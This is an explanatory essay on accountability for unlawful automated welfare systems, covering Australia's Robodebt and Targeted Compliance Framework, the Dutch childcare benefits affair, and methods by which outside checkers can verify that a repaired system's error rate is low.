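The anti-corruption commission at first refused to investigate. According to HR Career's *NACC drops robodebt probe*, the commission argued in 2024 that repeated investigations would be oppressive and might produce inconsistent results, and that it could not punish anyone or compensate the victims. The Canberra Times' *The corruption commission blew its chance at needed reform* objected that no other body could rule on whether the officials' conduct was corrupt under the commission's law.

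The refusal also had a procedural fault. The commissioner had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six people and left the final decision to a deputy, but he stayed too involved. In October 2024 the commission's inspector found in *NACC's decision not to investigate referrals from the Royal Commission* that this was misconduct arising from a mistake, with no intentional wrongdoing. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the refusal and decided in February 2025 that the commission should investigate all six.

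After 35 days of private hearings, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two retired officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It cleared Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino.

Withnell was a manager in the department that paid benefits. In early 2015, officials in the social services department, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that the averaging would need new legislation. On 27 February he told two of them that a revised proposal would not involve averaging, and he then had a subordinate make cosmetic changes to the document. He knew that what he had told them was false, because the savings depended on averaging. The proposal covered about 867,000 cases over three years, or 289,000 a year, while his department could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year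 by hand.

Wilson was a senior official in the social services department. When the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, her department had legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that she left this advice out of a first reply to the Ombudsman and, in a second, misleadingly suggested that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years. An honest reply would have given the Ombudsman a much better reason to object, though it might not have stopped the scheme.

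### Why the two commissions disagreed

The two commissions had partly different tasks. The Royal Commission asked what had gone wrong and whether anyone's conduct might be corrupt, while the anti-corruption commission had to decide whether it was. To find corruption, it had to show dishonesty or a breach of public trust, and it accepted that serious maladministration had occurred without treating that as corruption. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, but Australian law expects stronger evidence for more serious accusations.

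The two commissions also drew different conclusions about Morrison. In February 2015 he approved further work on a proposal that, according to the accompanying document, would require new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a month later stated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often settled such differences while developing a policy, that Morrison was not a lawyer, and that this was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. It also thought asking would have made no difference, because the officials had by then persuaded themselves that the scheme was lawful.

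That last point is speculative, since a direct question from a minister might have led someone to consult a lawyer. But it is a reasonable answer to the charge that he dishonestly avoided the truth. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) blamed officials for giving ministers inaccurate advice.

Important evidence was missing in Campbell's case. In 2017 her department hired the consultants PwC to review Robodebt, paid the final invoice of almost A$470,000 and never received the finished report. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect her reputation and the department's. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had stopped it because she feared a leak. It also concluded that Golightly was probably responsible for the decision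 not to seek outside legal advice in January 2017. Documents and witnesses supported parts of this account, but Golightly had died before the Royal Commission began and could not give her side, and surviving officials could benefit from blaming her.

The minister relied on the heads of departments, who relied on their deputies, who relied on their staff. Relying on subordinates is a good defence against an accusation of corruption, but it should not protect a minister from losing office, because a government could then run an unlawful scheme for years with nobody answering for it.

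### Why there was no prosecution

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, although the offences it considered carried up to five years in prison. The commission can compel people to answer questions, but a criminal court can't use those answers against them. Withnell admitted to the commission that he had written the changes to make it look as if averaging had gone. The commission thought that without that admission, a jury would have had a reasonable doubt about what he knew and intended.

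Many of the scheme's victims found this hard to accept. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville. The benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. ACOSS (2026), Australia's main welfare council, said the findings would be devastating for the victims and their families.

Compelling people to answer was probably still the right choice. The public learned how officials had misled a department and the Ombudsman, which a criminal trial might never have established. Investigators can limit the damage to any later prosecution by collecting emails and questioning less important witnesses before they compel the main suspects to speak. In this case, most of the documents were eight to eleven years old, and the Royal Commission had already questioned the suspects in public.

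### The Dutch government's resignation

On 15 January 2021 the whole Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. The resignation had little effect on most of the ministers, because an election was already due two months later and they stayed on as caretakers. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat in the election, and in January 2022 he formed another government with the same four parties. He later became secretary general of NATO.

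A few politicians also left their posts individually. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for benefits, had already resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier held the same responsibility, left the government immediately in January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the opposition Labour Party the day before the government fell. It is hard to tell from a collective resignation who was at fault, because ministers who ignored warnings resign alongside those who had nothing to do with benefits.

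The resignation also changed little for parents. The courts had already abandoned the strict repayment rule, and the government had promised victims €30,000 about three weeks before it resigned. A caretaker government then spent a year in office while the parties negotiated, and long afterwards the compensation scheme was still years behind schedule.

The threat of losing office may have achieved more than the resignation itself. The government made its €30,000 promise only days after a parliamentary committee published a damning report on the affair. Ministers who hope to keep their jobs have a strong reason to offer something quickly, but once they have resigned, parliament has used its heaviest penalty. Parliament would do better to demand a timetable for refunds first and remove the ministers if they miss it.

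### Whether blame stops people reporting errors

In *Just accountability structures*, Hirvonen (2023) argues that personal punishment can make automated systems more dangerous. She draws on research into accidents in aviation, railways and medicine. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes, but trials tend to be about finding one guilty person. Staff who expect punishment also stop reporting mistakes and near misses, so their organisation can't learn from them. In one study of British railways that she cites, frontline staff were reluctant to report problems to their superiors because of a culture of blame.

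An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose staff make 100 mistakes a year in setting up an agency's software. Each reported mistake harms 10 people before the agency fixes it, while each unreported one harms 1,000. If staff report 80% of them, the mistakes harm (80 × 10) + (20 × 1,000) = 20,800 people.

Now suppose the agency starts punishing mistakes. Staff become more careful and make only 80 mistakes, but report just half of them. Those mistakes harm (40 × 10) + (40 × 1,000) = 40,400 people, almost twice as many as without punishment. At that reporting rate, punishment would have to prevent at least 59 of the original 100 mistakes to reduce the number of people harmed.

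Hirvonen's main example is Finland, where the constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and an injured person can demand that an official be punished. A Finnish law on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. The draft she examined required authorities to record who had worked on a system, who was responsible for testing it and who had approved it. She worries that staff will see these records as a list of people to blame, but recognises that clear duties can protect an official who has fulfilled them.

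Robodebt partly supports her argument, because it suggests that fear of a manager can silence people just as fear of a court can. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard that Golightly routinely bullied her subordinates and that few of them dared to give her bad news. Colleagues described Withnell's division as a "grave yard" for public servants who had burnt out or fallen out of favour. The people designing this huge debt collection scheme knew little about benefits law and were afraid to say that the scheme might not work.

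The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who hides a fault may die because of it, and everyone notices a crash, but an official who hides a fault in a benefits system faces no such danger, and the people affected may never learn what happened. Hirvonen does not measure how punishment affects reporting in agencies that automate decisions, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Critics of the March findings fear that officials who escape punishment will do the same again. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports the Greens' complaint that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free". Robodebt's history gives this argument some support. The scheme had been widely criticised by the end of 2016, and the department paused it in January 2017. Officials who misled the Ombudsman that year faced no consequences at the time,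 and the scheme resumed.

The later Australian job-seeker cancellations are weaker evidence for it, because the officials apparently hadn't noticed that the software no longer matched the law. Fear of punishment couldn't have made them report a fault they didn't know about, although it might have made someone check. Still, the cancellations continued while the Royal Commission was holding its hearings, so even a national scandal did not prevent another unlawful system.

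### Separating error, recklessness and concealment

Aviation has a compromise that largely addresses both concerns. Under a 2014 EU regulation that Hirvonen describes, people who report a safety problem should not suffer for what they disclose. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Hirvonen accepts that criminal liability for such serious acts is compatible with a culture of learning.

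For automated decisions, this would mean no punishment for honest errors reported promptly, discipline for ignoring obvious risks, and the heaviest penalties for hiding known faults. The Robodebt findings show how these distinctions could work.

Two officials who helped design the scheme, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, believed that it needed no new law. Officials had long used averaging as a last resort after a full investigation, and the two men thought that applying it automatically to people who didn't reply was the same in principle. Both commissions accepted that they honestly believed this. Punishing them would have taught other officials to keep their reasoning out of emails, while a compulsory legal opinion would probably have exposed the mistake.

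Recklessness is harder to identify, because a risk often looks obvious only afterwards. The disciplinary inquiry found that Campbell had failed to seek legal advice or respond adequately to public criticism and staff complaints. No official body has called her reckless, but discipline makes sense for this kind of conduct. A manager who has received repeated warnings about a system should have to show what she did to check them. Managers who punish staff for bringing bad news should also face discipline, since this cuts off the agency's best source of warnings.

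Withnell and Wilson belong in the last group, although neither seems to have set out to harm anyone. The commission thought that pressure from Golightly might reduce Withnell's moral culpability. Wilson at first believed the assurance that the scheme would not use averaging. She later discovered that it did, but when the Ombudsman asked questions, she helped defend the scheme instead of explaining what had happened. She might have told the truth if she had been sure that the consequences would be mild for an early admission and severe for a cover-up.

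In practice, officials had an incentive to retire before they could be penalised. By the time the commission found that the two officials had acted corruptly, nine and eleven years after the events, both had retired and faced no penalty beyond publicity. Meanwhile, colleagues who had stayed in the public service had lost pay or rank for breaking its code of conduct. A law allowing former officials to be fined for concealing a fault, within a fixed period after they leave, would at least remove the advantage of retiring first.

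## Checking that the correction holds

After an order or settlement, the organisation usually reports that it has fixed the fault. Someone outside the organisation then has to check whether this is true, and whether it is still true a year later. The checker may be a regulator, a public auditor, an ombudsman or a court-appointed expert.

### What to ask for

| Demand | Good evidence | Not enough |
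|---|---|---|
| A named person responsible | A senior official who signs each report and can stop the system | A committee |
| A deadline | A date, with a consequence for missing it | "As soon as practicable" |
| A measured error rate | Wrong decisions as a share of all those checked | The number of complaints |
| Fresh samples | Recent decisions that the checker picks at random | Cases that the organisation picks |
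| Outcomes by group | A separate error rate for each group | An overall average |
| Proof that refunds arrived | Completed payments, compared with a list of everyone affected | The total amount approved |
| Publication | The method and the results, including bad ones | A statement that the work is finished |

The checker first has to decide what counts as an error, and should include every decision that the law or the facts did not support, even if the software worked as programmed.

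The sample should come from decisions made since the repair, because an organisation that knows the test cases in advance can adjust its software to pass them. Checking compliance with a deletion order requires other methods, because nobody can sample new decisions from a model that is supposed to have been deleted.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose a benefits agency has repaired its software. A checker picks 300 new decisions at random, has an expert decide each one again from the evidence, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of decisions checked gives this limit quickly, but it works only when the check finds no errors.

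Even one error weakens the result considerably.

| Errors found in 300 decisions | Share of the sample | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Sample needed for a 1% limit with this many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 628 |

The checker has to fix the sample size in advance and report every sample. If an agency with a true error rate of 1% drew 20 separate samples of 300 decisions, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one sample with no errors, and it could publish only that one.

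A limit of 1% may also be too high. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a month, it could be getting almost 1,000 of them wrong even if a sample of 300 contains no errors. That may be tolerable when the error is a late letter, but not when it is a cancelled benefit. To support a limit of 0.1%, the checker would need to find no errors in a sample of about 3,000 decisions.

Very small samples can show that a problem exists but give little information about how common it is. For the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), investigators watched recordings of four interviews about penalties for job seekers. In one, the official imposed a penalty without mentioning the right to a review. One failure in four is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 80%.

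### Who should be in the sample

Complainants' files are convenient to check, but they can make a repair look better than it is, because an agency may correct those cases and leave everyone else's alone. Pi and colleagues describe this in Arkansas, where officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care.

A check that covers people whether or not they complain can uncover far more errors. In Australia, private employment firms report job seekers who miss compulsory tasks. When someone already facing penalties misses another task, the benefits agency, Services Australia, investigates before imposing a penalty. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it investigated 18,170 such reports and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. Many of the people whose reports were rejected would probably never have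 complained. Common reasons for rejecting a report were illness and confusion about the date, time or place of an appointment.

An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, 2,000 of them about foster carers. The software gets 30% of the foster carers' cases wrong (600 people) but only 0.2% of the others (196 people). The overall error rate is 0.8%. A random sample of 300 would include about six foster carers and two or three errors, which the agency could easily dismiss as bad luck. A separate sample of 300 foster carers would include about 90 errors.

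To get enough cases from small groups, a checker can sample them at a higher rate and then weight the results to restore the true proportions. Yorke did this in her experiment with parliamentary questions because some topics made up less than 1% of the questions. She took 60 questions from each of the larger topics and every available question about culture.

The checker also needs to look at the steps that led to people facing the decision. First Nations people made up 46% of the Australian job seekers whose payments the authorities unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16% of the people using the employment service, so they were about 4.5 times as likely as other users to lose their payments in this way. The cancellation software applied the same rule to everyone, so testing it for bias would probably have found none. Earlier decisions, many of them made by the employment firms, determined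 who came close to cancellation.

### The 2017 report on Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme passed an outside check in April 2017. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, had investigated it after a wave of complaints.

Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, found that the department's letters had left out the phone number of the team that handled the debts. Many people did not realise that the software would average their income if they didn't enter it fortnight by fortnight. The department had also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so people had to find their own, sometimes from years earlier. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 automated reviews in a year, compared with about 20,000 under the old manual process.

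The report recommended useful improvements to an unlawful scheme, including clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and an evaluation before any expansion. It also recommended that the department reassess some debts to which it had added a 10% fee.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. By that standard, Mia's false debt of A$2,275 in the earlier example would count as accurate, because the department had only her total pay and the software divided it correctly. Glenn acknowledged that averaging overstated some debts, but treated this mainly as a reason to help people supply better information.

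His method made this conclusion more likely. The investigation relied heavily on complaints, so it concentrated on things that complainants could see, such as letters, phone lines and the website. His office received 241 complaints about these debts in the three months to January 2017, while the department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people during 2016. A random sample of people who had never replied would have revealed more, because their debts were the most likely to have been calculated from averages alone.

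The central legal question was whether the department could claim a debt without evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the 2017 report found that the scheme complied with law and policy. But The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that Glenn had taken none of the steps open to him to resolve whether the scheme was legal.

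Officials had made his job harder. The department running Robodebt had never given his office emails that warned of possible illegality. The New Daily (2023) reported that Louise Macleod, one of his senior investigators, was shocked to see them at the Royal Commission.

The social services department had also misled Glenn's office about its 2014 legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the department had deliberately withheld its lawyers' instructions, which would have exposed the deception. It also found that a more favourable legal opinion from 2017 was wrong, and that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

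InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports Glenn's evidence that he had doubted the department's advice and should have sent the matter to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out. The Royal Commission thought he should have kept them in. It concluded that his investigation did "more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's defenders a way to deflect criticism.

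The scheme continued, and the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017. In April 2019 a new Ombudsman checked whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations from 2017, and announced "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). But those recommendations had left out the main fault, and seven months later the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

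### What powers would have helped

Glenn admitted that he already had one useful option, which was to refer the question of the scheme's legality to a court or tribunal. New powers alone would therefore not have solved the problem, but a duty to use that option would have helped. An ombudsman with serious doubts about a scheme's legality should have to refer the question if the agency cannot resolve those doubts within, say, 60 days.

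He also needed the power to keep the scheme suspended until he had an answer. The department had paused Robodebt in January 2017 to fix practical problems, so extending the pause would have disrupted little. The government would have objected to losing the expected savings, but it eventually had to refund the money.

Better access to documents would have been of limited help, because Glenn already knew how averaging worked and a tribunal could have ruled on its legality without seeing the missing emails. The head of each department should still have to certify that it has disclosed all relevant legal advice, along with the instructions behind it, and face a penalty for a false statement. Dishonest officials may hide things anyway.

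The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. It is less clear whether a future ombudsman would be more willing to say that a popular savings measure may be unlawful.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Services Australia was soon involved in another unlawful system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which is the employment department's set of rules for penalising job seekers. People who repeatedly miss tasks move through a series of warnings and penalties. At the last stage, they lose their payment for at least four weeks and have to apply again.

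The cancellations became unlawful in April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the rule, giving officials discretion. An official still recorded only that the person had no reasonable excuse, and the software then cancelled the payment automatically.

A year earlier, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Services Australia had seen a draft of the law, asked the employment department why "must" had been removed, and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change how anything worked, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The department's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording.

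Both agencies had quality checks, but staff checked decisions against their existing understanding of the law. The department could not show that its software tests covered the law at all. Outside lawyers finally noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on something else.

The department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. It took nearly six weeks to formally request legal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. Another 45 people wrongly lost payments after that, under a related rule that the department did not pause until September. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people by letter that they might lose their payment if they missed another task.

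The authorities had made 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. By 1 December 2025 they had repaid 604 of those people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The department generally refused compensation if it thought a lawful decision would also have ended in cancellation. Such a person may have lost nothing in the end, but the Ombudsman thought it unfair to expect people to find old evidence after an official error and three years of delay. The employment firms' notes on people's circumstances were often too thin to show how a lawful decision would have ended, so the department should have given job seekers the benefit of the doubt.

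The 964 cases may be a small part of the problem. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments illegally cancelled. The estimate covers far more than the one rule behind the 964 cases, and the group campaigns on the issue, so the figure needs an independent check.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, promised in August 2026 to bring back paused penalties only once he was satisfied they would be lawful. On 26 October the department resumed two of them. It can again cancel payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. The type of cancellation that affected the 964 remains paused until early 2027,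 when the government promises more human involvement. The department also began inviting people to claim compensation in October.

Welfare groups doubt that the department is ready. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that five members of the department's own advisory group said the department had not answered their questions about legality and that callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours. The department points to "necessary IT changes" and better training, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026).

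Independently checking a sample of new decisions would be a good way to settle this disagreement. The department's main page on the restart describes testing and mapping but gives no error rate. Before the pause, the department was cancelling more than 80,000 payments a year under the rules on reconnecting, according to the Antipoverty Centre. At that pace, a checker would have 300 decisions to examine within two days, though spreading the sample over several weeks would be better.

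### How organisations resist correction

Pi and colleagues classified how organisations responded to challenges in 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems. The table gives examples from the study, with signs a checker could look for.

| Response | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | Nobody will sign the progress report |
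| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of care, while nearly half had lost a substantial number | Reports give totals or averages but no breakdown |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to go through its own appeals before they could sue | Complaints fall after the agency adds a step |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson called England's 2020 exam formula "robust" | Claims of accuracy come without test results |
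| Withholding information | UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose about its algorithm | Documents arrive late or without their attachments |
| Conceding little, or late | Idaho delayed court-ordered reforms for years | Deadlines move, or only complainants get help |

The study cannot show how common each response is. Some denials are true. A supplier may have had no control over how a customer used its software, and an organisation may need more time because the repair is difficult. The signs therefore justify asking for evidence, but they do not prove bad faith.

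Small or late concessions are the hardest to judge because they look like progress. Idaho lost the case over its home care formula and in 2017 was ordered to replace it. The state had still not fully done so when Pi and colleagues wrote their 2026 study. They conclude that after people win in court, the outcome depends mainly on whether anyone can enforce the ruling.

Accepting a recommendation can be a symbolic concession too. In 2022 Australia's Parliament required the employment department to set out protections for job seekers who use its digital services. After the Robodebt inquiry, the department delayed this work to keep the protections consistent with wider reforms. In August 2025 it accepted the Ombudsman's recommendation to complete them, but they were still a draft in late October 2026. A checker should therefore count the recommendations an agency has carried out, not those it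 has accepted, and record a date and evidence for each.

Checks also have to continue after the first good result. It would be reasonable to check three months after the repair, then once a year, and also whenever the software, the staffing or the law changes. The Australian cancellations became unlawful without anyone altering the software, so checks tied only to software updates would have missed them.
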